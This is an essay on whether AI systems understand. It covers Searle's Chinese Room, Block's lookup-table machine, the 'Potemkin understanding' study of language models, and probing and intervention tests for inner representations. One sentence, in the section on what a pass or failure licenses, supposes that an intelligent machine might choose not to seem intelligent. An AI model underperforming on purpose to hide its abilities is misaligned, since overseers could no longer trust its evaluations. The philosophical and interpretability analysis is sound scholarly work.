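On Searle's standard, convincing behaviour is evidence of intentional states until we learn how a system produces it. Critics combined the earlier replies and imagined a robot with a simulated brain and behaviour indistinguishable from a human's. Searle agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute intentionality to the robot if we knew nothing more about it. But if we discovered that a man inside was matching symbols by rules, he said, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". He thinks we credit apes and dogs with intentional states because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to ourselves.

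The room's Chinese answers would therefore be some evidence of understanding to people outside, but only until those people opened the door and found the program. On Searle's view, no further discovery about symbols and rules could restore that evidence, whether they found a concept card, a larger network of cards, a simulation of neurons or a supply of symbols from a camera. But finding the program wouldn't prove that nothing in the room understands, since Searle holds that our brains also run any number of programs.

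Positive evidence would have to concern the causes of consciousness. Searle's example is thirst. He wrote that a peptide called angiotensin II causes neurons in the hypothalamus to fire, and that these firings produce certain kinds of thirst. If we knew as much about how a brain produces a conscious thought about a hamburger, we could look for the same causal powers in a chip or a Martian. In 1980 he compared this to asking whether a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But a biologist can measure the products of photosynthesis, whereas we usually learn about other people's thoughts from what they say and do. Searle would set aside that kind of evidence in a machine once he knew about its program.

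A test that satisfied Searle would examine a machine's material as well as its program, so it could give different results for two machines that ran the same program and gave the same answers. It might also give the same result for a room that copies each answer from a list and a room that works out its answers with a hamburger card. Searle could accept that the difference between these rooms is useful to know, as weak AI allows. Even if he is right that neither room has a thought about lunch, investigators could try to tell them apart by asking new questions, or by altering the card and seeing which answers change.

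## What questions put from outside can show

Searle's case against the room already relies on a test, in which someone asks the operator in English whether he understands the Chinese stories and he says no. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Searle as finding it "quite obvious" that he would not understand a word of them. A more searching version is to show the operator a hamburger and ask him to write its name in Chinese. He cannot pick out the right character, even though he has written it many times.

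### The operator in two languages

Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, argues that the Chinese Room argument is unsound even if its only target is the view that thinking is computation. He also objects that a sincere denial of understanding can be mistaken. People can be wrong in this way about some of their abilities. A man may swear he has forgotten his old telephone number and then dial it without hesitating.

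The hamburger test partly meets this objection because the operator has to do something rather than report on himself. You could improve it by giving him ten photographs of food and ten slips with their Chinese names, and having him pair them off even if he thinks he is guessing. A person who guesses gets one pair right on average. He would get eight or more right by luck only about once in 79,000 attempts, so that score would be good evidence that his denial was wrong. But nothing in Searle's story gives the operator a way to do better than chance, because his rules connect the characters only with other characters.

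So the operator fails the test, and Hauser's objection doesn't change that. But a Chinese speaker who knows no English would also fail if you asked her in English what a story was about. The test shows that the operator's English is not connected to his Chinese output, but it can't show whether anything on the Chinese side understands.

You can show this by talking about the same thing in both languages. Suppose you tell the operator in English that the hamburger in the story was made of wax, then ask in Chinese whether it was safe to eat. A bilingual person would use what she had just heard, but the room will answer as if you had said nothing. The virtual mind reply predicts this lack of contact.

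In 2005, Christian Kaernbach tried to test the virtual mind theory on people. His participants learned the arithmetic of a finite field, a limited set of numbers with its own rules for adding and multiplying. In a field of five numbers, for example, sums wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 3 + 4 = 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters. The participants worked first from a table and later from memory, like the operator who memorises his rulebook. Those who did not know what the letters stood for mastered the rules but reported no grasp of their meaning. Kaernbach then looked in the pattern of their reaction times for signs of a virtual mind that they couldn't report on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his results were negative.

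The experiment shows that people can do what Searle imagined, at least on a small scale. It is weak evidence against virtual minds, because hardly anyone who believes in them would expect a short table of letters to produce one. It is also unclear what the participants were missing, since they had learned how every letter combined with every other, which is most of what there is to know about a finite field. Someone who had learned only how the character for "hamburger" combines with other characters would still have a lot to learn about hamburgers.

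### Block's machine

If you can't learn much from the operator, you can question the room in Chinese and judge it by its answers. The purest form of this approach says that sensible answers are enough. On this view, anything able to reply sensibly to whatever you say to it is intelligent, where "intelligent" means that it has thought or reason, not that it is cleverer than average. In 1981, Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine meant to refute this view. It works as follows:

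1. The programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. The list is finite, since there are only so many keys to press in that time.
2. They keep the strings in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To make the replies convincing, they write them as one person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. The examiner types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
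4. The examiner types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It goes on like this for the hour.

The machine can respond sensibly to anything the examiner might type, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius until you find out that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

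Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He doesn't require a system to work as we do. He imagines Martians whose psychology is very different from ours, and says that denying their intelligence would be chauvinism. He also says that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than a person, had produced the replies on its tapes, because all it does is search a list.

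A lookup table of this kind could be the rulebook in Searle's room. Block mentions someone who memorises responses in Chinese but understands only English. With this rulebook, the systems reply looks hopeless, because neither the operator nor anything else in the room works out what to say about the hamburger. But this verdict should not be extended to every rulebook. Block argues against one very simple process, not against programs in general as Searle does, and he thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent even if a person inside carries out the steps.

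Anyone who defends the behavioural standard by accepting that the machine thinks must also credit it with thinking up a pun that it only found on a tape. Dennett suggested a better defence, requiring a system to produce its sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition about what happens inside the system.

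### How big the table would be

Suppose the examiner uses only 1,000 words and asks questions of exactly 20 words. There are 1,000 choices for each word, so the number of possible strings is

1,000²⁰ = (10³)²⁰ = 10⁶⁰.

Most of these strings are nonsense, but there are 10⁶⁰ of them for the first question alone. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

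Block was not troubled by this, because the behavioural standard was supposed to define intelligence, and a machine that is only logically possible is enough to refute a definition. He also thought that programmers could shrink the machine by limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, storing the shared beginnings of conversations only once, and filling gaps with evasive remarks. He admitted that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

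In a test of an actual room, though, the size of the store matters a great deal, because the examiner only needs to rule out machines that could fit in the building. A question that is easy to work out, but very unlikely to be in any store of feasible size, will usually distinguish a system that works out its answers from one that looks them up.

### Must a finite rulebook compute?

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that Searle's rulebook could not be a lookup table. To pass for a Chinese speaker, the rulebook has to answer "What is four times thirty-seven?" and the same question about any other pair of numbers. A table would need an entry for each of infinitely many pairs, which a finite book cannot hold, so the rulebook must use a method, such as rules for carrying digits. Choi thinks the same reasoning applies to questions about geography, history and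 hypothetical situations, which are also endless.

This argument is valid if the questions can be of any length, but every examiner has limited time. Suppose the numbers have at most *d* digits. There are then 10ᵈ of them, counting zero, and 10²ᵈ ordered pairs to multiply. With three digits, that is a million products, which would fill a few thick volumes. With 40 digits, it is 10⁸⁰, about one entry for every atom in the observable universe. So once the length is limited, the argument shows only that a table is impossible in practice, and only if the limit is large.

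Choi concedes that Block's challenge "appears to survive" when the conversation has a limit, but makes the practical argument that a full table for conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Block answered those who wanted to remove the limit altogether by pointing out that people die, so no human being could pass a test that lasted 500 years. In a test without any limit, the room would have to meet a higher standard than anyone sets for a Chinese speaker.

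A second weakness is that passing for a Chinese speaker doesn't require answering every arithmetic problem. A stranger asked to multiply two 40-digit numbers will probably laugh rather than answer. A rulebook with a table of small products and a page of excuses for everything else might seem more human than one that always gave the right answer. The argument therefore works only for a room that answers long arithmetic problems correctly.

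If it does, a few questions are enough. Suppose the examiner picks *k* questions at random from *N* possible ones, and the room has stored the answers to *M* of them. If it can't work anything out, the chance that it has all the answers is about

(*M* / *N*)ᵏ.

With 20-digit numbers, *N* is 10⁴⁰. Even an impossibly large library of 10²⁰ entries would contain the answer to only one random question in 10²⁰, so one correct product would be almost conclusive evidence that something in the room was multiplying.

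The room would have shown that it has a method for multiplying, which a pocket calculator also has. Choi wants to conclude more broadly that correct syntax is sufficient for meaning wherever there is a definite standard of correctness. This is at least arguable for arithmetic, since how numbers combine is a large part of what they are. It is a much weaker reason to think that the room has states about hamburgers. Choi leaves the origin of intentionality for separate treatment.

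Choi also defines "knowing" in a way that an examiner can't test by asking questions from outside. A system knows a domain if it can give more and more independent answers as the domain grows while its description stays the same length. A circuit for adding numbers needs more parts for longer numbers, so by this definition it doesn't know addition, but a short program that gives the same answers does. Choi points out that the two can agree over any finite range, so an examiner who asks finitely many questions can't tell them apart by their answers.

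### Questions that are hard to prepare for

A simple program can fool an examiner who asks only obvious questions. Block describes ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for key words, so "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. But the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

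An examiner can test a room that talks about restaurants by combining familiar things in unfamiliar ways. For example, a man orders a hamburger at a lighthouse, and a gull flies off with everything except the bun. Does he still have any meat? Anyone with the concepts can answer, even though no restaurant script covers gulls. This applies Gareth Evans's generality constraint. The examiner has to vary many parts at once, because a program with a rule about theft might handle this story by keeping a list of what the thief took. That would still be more than recall, but it would show very little about the program's grasp of hamburgers in particular.

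You can also present the same facts in another form. Instead of a story, the room gets a restaurant bill that lists one hamburger and one coffee, with the hamburger crossed out and "burnt" written beside it. Someone who understands can say what probably happened, or turn a story into a bill. Success is evidence that the answers don't depend on one familiar pattern of words. Failure is harder to interpret, because a system may have the concept without knowing how bills work. A photograph would be an unfair test of the sealed room for the same reason, but a good test of a robot with a camera.

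Rephrasing a question tests whether a system's answers are consistent. The answers to "Did he eat the hamburger?" and "Was the hamburger still on his plate when he walked out?" should fit together. If people wrote each entry in a table separately, the entries might contradict each other, but careful writers would avoid this, and a simple program could turn many wordings into one before looking up the answer. Consistency is therefore easier to fake than answers to new combinations. An examiner learns more from statements that look alike but differ in meaning, such as "the waiter brought the customer soup" and "the customer brought the waiter soup".

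The fourth kind of question defines a new word and asks the room to apply it. Suppose a "morrel" is any dish that a customer sends back and the cook then eats. We can ask the room whether the burnt hamburger was a morrel, and what would have to change in the story to make it one. The programmers can't have prepared answers about a word you just invented. Only Block's full table would contain them, because it covers every string of letters that anyone could type. This is probably the best of the four kinds for detecting an ordinary store of answers. But being able to use a definition made of other words doesn't show what those words mean to the room.

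### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) also start from definitions in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Large language models are programs that learn to continue text by training on huge amounts of it, and people often test them with exams written for humans. Mancoridis and colleagues ask when a good mark on such an exam is evidence that a model understands a concept.

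A few questions are enough for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner who knows the usual mistakes can choose questions that expose them. The paper makes this exact:

- Let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept. An interpretation *f* marks each string in *X* as a valid or invalid use of the concept, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation.
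- Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that a human might have.
- A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* is *f*\*.
- A model has *potemkin understanding* if it agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but its interpretation is not *f*\*.

The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only facades. The argument is that correct answers to the keystone questions guarantee understanding only if a system misunderstands things in the ways people do. If a model can misunderstand what a haiku is in some way that no human would, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. This is a good argument, and it applies equally to the Chinese Room, because Chinese exams aren't designed to detect candidates who have memorised replies to every question without knowing what any of them means.

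To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as analogy and slant rhyme; nine ideas from game theory, such as Nash equilibrium; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each concept and treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models then had to use the concept by classifying examples, generating new ones under constraints, and editing examples so that the concept did or did not apply. To reduce the chance that a model had already seen the answers, the researchers took some of the literary examples from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended.

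The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often a model answered wrongly when it had defined the concept correctly. For classifying, the paper doubles the error rate so that guessing, which would get 50% wrong, scores 1. The table halves those published figures to give the actual share of wrong answers.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
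| Claude 3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said the word didn't rhyme. It is hard to think of a person who would do all three.

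Another test measured this kind of inconsistency across nine models. Each model produced five examples and five non-examples of every concept, then classified each one in a separate query. Overall, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases and o3-mini in fewer than 2%.

The last procedure was automatic. When a model correctly answered a question from a standard exam, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them and mark its answers. They also had it write subtly wrong answers and mark those. About 31% of the marks were wrong, judged by whether the model had been asked for a right or a wrong answer. The paper calls this rate a lower bound because the procedure misses cases where a model accepts an answer it got wrong.

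These results are good evidence that these models could define a concept correctly and still misuse it. They are weaker evidence that the mistakes were inhuman, because the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. The researchers do give examples of errors they think no human who understood the concept would make. But plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one, so a correct definition may not be enough to show understanding even in people. The researchers raise a similar worry about the quadratic formula. In a simulation, they therefore required correct classifications as well as a definition, but this made the models only modestly more reliable on ten further questions.

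Some tasks also tested more than the concept. In game theory, a model might have to invent a three-by-three game with no repeated payoffs and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generating task in game theory, which may reflect trouble meeting several constraints at once as much as trouble with the concepts. For the psychological biases, the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists about a Reddit post. DeepSeek-R1 got 41% of those classifications wrong but only 9% of the ones in game theory, where there is less room for disagreement.

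The paper calls potemkins "ubiquitous", but Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases. The two extra tests also differ in which models did worst. Gemini 2.0 rarely contradicted itself about its own examples but had the highest potemkin rate in the automatic test. Claude 3.5, which had the lowest rate in that test, was among the most inconsistent about its own examples. The tests probably measure several different weaknesses. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to later models, but the argument about exams doesn't depend on the figures.

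### What a pass and a failure license

If the room answers many questions that nobody could have prepared for, you can conclude that it works out its answers. On Dennett's standard, you can also credit it with beliefs, provided no simpler method predicts what it will say. On most other standards, you would still have to know how it works out its answers.

Block gives a reason for caution here too. He imagines a robot that looks and acts like you. In its head is a very small person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, that describes your psychology. When somebody asks the robot in English who its favourite philosopher is, the small person gets a description of the sounds, deduces that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it. The robot would pass all four kinds of question if you would. Block thinks it arguably has no thoughts of its own, though he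 admits he hasn't fully argued for this, and a supporter of the systems reply would disagree. The robot has no giant table, so showing that a system doesn't use one can't settle whether it thinks.

You can conclude very little from a single failure, because the question may have been unclear, the format unfamiliar or the sum too long. Block points out that an intelligent machine might even believe that it was better off not seeming intelligent. If the room often fails when you change only the wording, you can conclude that whatever produces its answers is tied to the wording. It may still have some concept, since a person can understand "hamburger" well enough when ordering lunch but poorly in a riddle.

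The pattern of the room's mistakes can be more informative than their number. Suppose the room says that hamburgers come in bowls, that people eat them with spoons, and that a dropped one would soak the carpet. Every answer is wrong, but each is what you would expect from something that took a hamburger to be a kind of soup. One mistaken inner state would explain them all, whereas scattered mistakes would give no such reason to believe in a single state. But someone could have written the soup answers one by one into a lookup table. To rule that out, you would have to find the state, change it, and see whether all three mistakes disappeared together.

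## Testing inside the system for a link between word and concept

Investigators have to look inside the room to find out whether one mistaken inner state causes several wrong answers. Some of the paper there will relate to hamburgers, but a mark on it, or a number in a computer's memory, could help cause an answer without standing for anything. The investigators therefore need a way to tell which marks or numbers stand for something.

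### Two early definitions

Schank's group was already defining understanding by what happens inside a program before Searle wrote. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) called the program SAM "capable of using scripts to understand". By "understand", Schank meant building a causal chain of conceptualizations, which are records of events or states in a notation independent of any natural language. In the burnt hamburger story, the chain might lead from the order to the overcooked meat, then to the customer's anger and his walking out.

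This standard is stricter than requiring only good answers. Block's machine fails it because it builds nothing, and investigators can check for a chain by stopping the program and printing its memory. But Schank said that the chain *represents* what took place, which is the point in dispute. If someone replaced every label in SAM's memory with a random number and adjusted the program to match, SAM would print the same answers, but its chain would no longer look like lunch to anyone who read it. A chain's resemblance to lunch in the eyes of its programmers is therefore weak evidence that it is about lunch.

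In 2002, Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, and Stuart Eisenstadt proposed a definition of understanding that included a tie to the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought nobody could settle whether computers understand without a definition that supplies a test. They drew on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who distinguished a word's extension, the things it applies to, from its intension, which determines what those things are. You can think of the intension of "hamburger" as a procedure that accepts hamburgers and rejects sausages. For Simon and Eisenstadt, understanding a word means using a suitable intension. They discussed three actual programs and concluded that computers do understand, because computers learn intensions by associating words with what they detect through their senses. They thought this was easier to establish for a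 machine than for a person, since we can see exactly how the machine works.

They agreed with Searle about the man in the room and compared him to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. By their definition, the sealed room as a whole also fails for "hamburger", because its procedures never encounter a hamburger. It might pass for the Chinese term for "question mark", because it does receive question marks.

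However, a procedure can pick out the right things without being about them. In a restaurant that wraps only its hamburgers in red paper, a robot could find every hamburger by looking for red. A program could also contain an excellent procedure for recognising hamburgers but not use it to produce its answers. Investigators therefore need to know what a state carries information about and whether the system uses that information.

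### Information, use and misrepresentation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Harding turned requirements like these into tests for neural networks. A neural network is a program that passes lists of numbers, called activation vectors, through a series of layers. Harding divides the network at one of these vectors into an "upstream system", which turns an input into the vector, and a "downstream system", which turns the vector into an output. You can divide the Chinese Room in the same way if the operator makes notes on a story and then answers questions from his notes.

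Harding suggests that the states a system goes through while doing a task represent a property of its inputs if they meet three criteria:

1. *Information*: the states carry information about the property.
2. *Use*: the system uses that information to do the task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: a state could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

She imagines a language model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, you need to know what it would mean for a model to take a word for a verb, and to be wrong about it.

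Showing that a system's state carries information about something is not enough to show that the state represents it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that if information were enough, your heart rate would represent how excited you are. They also describe someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, so that at first she reaches left for things on her right. Her visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, even though its states carry as much information about location as before, since flipping an image loses no information. To explain her mistake, you also have to consider how she uses the information when she reaches.

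*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if representing were just carrying information in Dretske's strict sense, mistakes would be impossible. Harding uses a weaker, statistical notion, under which a state that usually occurs with hamburgers can carry information about them and still occasionally be wrong.

She does not offer the criteria as a complete theory, and she applies them relative to a task the investigator chooses. This lets her set aside Harnad's grounding problem, because a state can pass her tests for representing nouns, for example, whether or not any of the system's states are about the world beyond its text.

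### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps information and use but drops misrepresentation. On this account, a system's inner state represents a feature if:

1. the state carries information about the feature;
2. the system can exploit that information;
3. exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances;
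4. the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman claims that the four conditions are sufficient together, but not that each is necessary. The account also doesn't tie a representation to one task. If you have a map of Toronto, it should help explain how you get between any two points in the city, not just how you made one trip.

Harding includes misrepresentation because representations should help to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that success and failure also depend on how a system uses a representation. If you line up an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round, you will reliably get lost. You can still find your way with a map that gets only the highways right, as long as you stay on them.

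These examples show why we shouldn't infer an error in the map from an error in the driving. But they don't show that a map could be incapable of being wrong, and the second map is in fact wrong about the side streets. Yetman also argues that knowledge is a kind of representation and can't be false. Harding could reply that a state of the same kind could have been false, though it would not then have been knowledge. The disagreement matters less in practice because, on both accounts, investigators should change a state and see whether the system's behaviour changes accordingly.

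### Three rulebooks with the same answers

An invented example makes the tests easier to compare. Eight short stories in Chinese each describe a man who orders a hamburger. The stories imply whether he eats it and whether he pays, without stating either outright. In two he eats it and pays, in two he eats it and slips out without paying, in two he leaves it uneaten but pays, and in two he leaves it uneaten and storms out without paying.

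After each story, the operator receives six yes-or-no questions. Three depend on eating: did the man eat the hamburger, was it still on his plate when he left, and did he go away hungry? Three depend on paying: did he pay, did he leave owing money, and did the restaurant earn anything from him? That makes 48 answers, and three different rulebooks get them all right:

- **Book 1** has 48 unrelated entries. The operator finds the entry that matches both the story and the question, and copies out the answer.
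- **Book 2** lists shapes to look for in the story. Depending on what he finds, the operator writes a circle or a cross on one slip of paper, and a star or a bar on another. He puts the story away and answers from the slips. The first slip determines the three answers about eating, and the second determines the three about paying.
- **Book 3** has one row of answers for each story, in no particular order. The operator finds the story's row number, writes it down, puts the story away and looks up each answer in that row.

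In Book 2, the operator writes a circle for exactly those stories in which the man ate, though nothing in the book explains this to the operator. The table compares the books on the tests described below.

| Test | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about eating | 1 bit, in the entry number | 1 bit, in the circle or cross | 1 bit, in the row number |
| Reading that state for a story left out of the probe's training | No better than chance | Correct | No better than chance |
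| Answers that change for one story | 1, if you alter an entry | 3, if you flip the circle or cross | 0, 3 or 6, depending on the new row number |
| Answers about a ninth story | None | 6, if the story contains shapes the rules cover | None |

The ninth story would distinguish Book 2 from the other books without anyone opening the door. But once the story was known, somebody could add a ninth row to Book 3 or six entries to Book 1.

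### Reading a state with a probe

A probe is a small, separate program that predicts a property from a system's inner states. To train one, you give it states from many inputs, with the right label for each, and adjust it to reduce its errors. The probe never receives the inputs themselves. You then test it on states from new inputs.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes this training as a way of estimating mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. If *Z* is the property and *h* is the state,

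*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is your uncertainty about the property before you see the state, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains afterwards. The man eats in half of the stories, so before you look at Book 2's first slip your uncertainty is 1 bit, as with a fair coin. The circle or cross removes all of it, so it carries 1 bit about eating. It carries nothing about paying, since half of the men who ate paid and so did half of those who didn't.

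Nobody can compute this sum directly for a large network, but a probe gives a lower limit. If the probe's expected cross-entropy, a measure of its error in bits, is *L*, the state carries at least *H*(*Z*) − *L* bits of information about the property *Z*. For example, if the property has 1 bit of uncertainty and the probe's expected cross-entropy is 0.2 bit, the state carries at least 0.8 bit.

This measure does not distinguish the three rulebooks. A row number in Book 3 and an entry number in Book 1 each identify the story, and therefore whether the man ate. But suppose you train a probe on six stories and test it on the other two. It can learn from Book 2 that circles go with eating, so it will get both new stories right. If it is trained on Book 3, it learns only whether the man ate for each of six row numbers, which doesn't help with the other two. Harding requires a probe to succeed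 on new inputs, so the row number fails her practical test for information about eating, even though the formula gives it a full bit.

A control task can reveal the same weakness. Investigators randomly shuffle the labels "ate" and "did not eat" among the stories and train the probe again. With no real pattern to learn, the probe can score well only by memorising. A probe given row numbers could memorise any set of labels and get all eight stories right, but if it had only a circle or a cross, even the best reading would get only about five right on average. Harding credits the method to a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang and sees it as a way to exclude probes that succeed by memorising.

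A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself rather than detect it in the system. Suppose the operator copies out each story before doing anything else. A Chinese reader could tell from the copy whether the man in the story ate, but only by working it out herself. An activation vector may likewise preserve nearly everything about the input, so a powerful probe can do the same. Investigators therefore prefer small, linear probes, which do little more than take a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector.

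A simple probe can miss information that the system can use. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, in which an adult can surely follow any clues that a child can, and may be able to follow others too. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists common assumptions about how networks store concepts, including that each concept corresponds to one direction in the space of activations and that this direction is the same in every context. Methods that rely on these assumptions work badly, or not at all, if the network stores the concept in some other way.

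Even a well-chosen probe can't show that the system uses what the probe finds. If the operator wrote a circle or a cross on a slip for each story but then answered from Book 1, a probe would read the slips perfectly, but they would have no effect on the answers.

### Changing a state

You can test whether the operator uses a slip by changing it before he answers. Replacing Book 2's circle with a cross changes the three answers about eating but not the three about paying. Altering an entry in Book 1 changes only one answer.

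You could also smudge the first slip until he can't read it. He should then have to guess about eating but still be right about paying. Harding calls this an "ablate" intervention and says it must make the output worse in the expected way. In an example she quotes from a referee, a model continues the phrase "the man with the children" with a 99% probability for "is" and 1% for "are". If you remove its information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model instead puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", the change has not shown that the model was using that information.

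One state can carry information about several properties. If Book 2 used a single slip with four possible symbols, a careless change to it could also affect the answers about paying. To address this, Harding proposes training probes for the other properties and checking that their readings stay roughly the same after the intervention. Nobody can train a probe for every property, so investigators have to decide which ones might matter.

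A convenient way to change a state is to replace it with one from another input. For a story in which the man ate his hamburger, you might use the first slip from a story in which he left it. In a network, you would copy the activation vector across. Harding points out that this assumes the copied state is correct. If the operator had mistakenly written a circle for the story in which the man left his hamburger, the swap would change nothing, and you might wrongly conclude that the operator never used the slip.

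Swapping can also make Book 3 look like Book 2. If we give a story in which the man ate and paid the row number of one in which he left the hamburger but paid, the three answers about eating change and the other three stay the same. But we have to know what is in the rows to choose that swap. Most other row numbers would change the answers about paying, and one would change nothing. In Book 2, changing a circle to a cross has the same effect for every story, including a ninth story that its rules cover.

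A system may be using a state even if intervening on that state changes nothing. Yetman gives the example of a house burned down by a simultaneous grease fire and lightning strike, when either would have been enough. Suppose Book 2 made the operator write the circle on two slips and answer that the man ate if either slip had a circle. Flipping one slip would not change the answer. You would have to flip both together to discover that the operator was using them, which is practical because you can give the room the same story as often as you like.

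### New stories and near matches

Yetman's third condition requires robust success, so it excludes Book 3's row number as a representation of eating. A slight change to a story can leave the operator with no matching row. But Yetman accepts that robustness has no fixed threshold, and it also depends on which changes you care about. Book 2 would also fail if a story used shapes that its rules didn't mention.

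A better version of Book 3 could send the operator to the row for the most similar story. Yetman discusses a translation program that works this way. It has never seen "kitty", but it gives the French word *chaton* because "kitty" shares pairs of letters with "kitten". Some critics of language models say they do this kind of approximate lookup. Yetman replies that the program compares the new word with stored representations of features such as letter pairs, so approximate lookup is one way of using representations.

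That seems right, but the features here are only of spelling. The same program might well translate "kite" as *chaton*, since "kite" also shares letter pairs with "kitten". If the operator chose the nearest story by counting shared characters, he might often answer correctly about a ninth story. But he would make mistakes when two stories used nearly the same characters and the man ate in only one of them.

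### One error behind several answers

Suppose the operator misreads one of the four stories in which the man ate, and writes a cross instead of a circle. A circle still guarantees that the man ate, but he also ate in one of the five stories with a cross. An event with one chance in five has an uncertainty of 0.72 bit, so the information that the mark carries about eating falls to

1 − (3/8 × 0 + 5/8 × 0.72) ≈ 0.55 bit.

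The room now answers that the man did not eat, that his hamburger was still on the plate and that he left hungry. All three answers are false but consistent with one another. If investigators change the cross to a circle, the room answers all three questions correctly. By Harding's test, the cross was a misrepresentation, because correcting it improves the output as expected. Three misprints in Book 1 could produce the same false answers, but correcting one misprint would leave the other two answers false.

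To search for errors of this kind, you can collect a system's wrong answers, look for groups that a single mistaken state would explain, and then try to correct that state. It also helps to read the state with a probe, because the state may be correct and the fault may lie in how the system uses it. Suppose a printer had swapped "yes" and "no" throughout Book 2's answers about eating. All 24 of those answers would be wrong, and flipping any one of the eight circles and crosses would correct three of them. An investigator who looked only at the answers would think that all eight marks were wrong, when the marks are correct and the book uses them wrongly. Harding's test avoids this mistake because it requires a correction to move the probe's reading towards the truth, and a probe would already read these marks correctly.

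### Conditions for a belief

Having a mark that stands for eating is much less than believing that the man ate. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions for something closer to belief in large language models. They look for internal tags that label sentences as true or false and that the model uses to decide what to output. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work well on models. For example, you can learn which of two things a person thinks is more likely by asking her to bet a dollar on one of them, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not care about money.

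Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions, which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. *Accuracy*: the tags are mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
2. *Coherence*: the tags are consistent with one another, stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and extend to combinations of sentences.
3. *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the tags works on every subject.
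4. *Use*: the model relies on the tags, as it would on beliefs, to decide what to output.

You can test accuracy by training a probe on settled facts. But the facts on any such list will also share other properties, such as being easy to check online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe may detect one of these properties instead of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein found that some earlier probes failed on sentences containing "not".

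You can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the model should not tag both answers as true. This test is weak alone, because tags for what most Westerners believe could also be coherent. Testing for uniformity helps rule out such alternatives. For example, you could train a probe on sentences about cities and see whether it also works on sentences about numbers. A model that fails this test might still keep track of the truth, but in a different way for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein say it would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single inner representation of them. They accept that uniformity is partly a practical requirement, because investigators couldn't do much with tags they had to find anew for every sentence.

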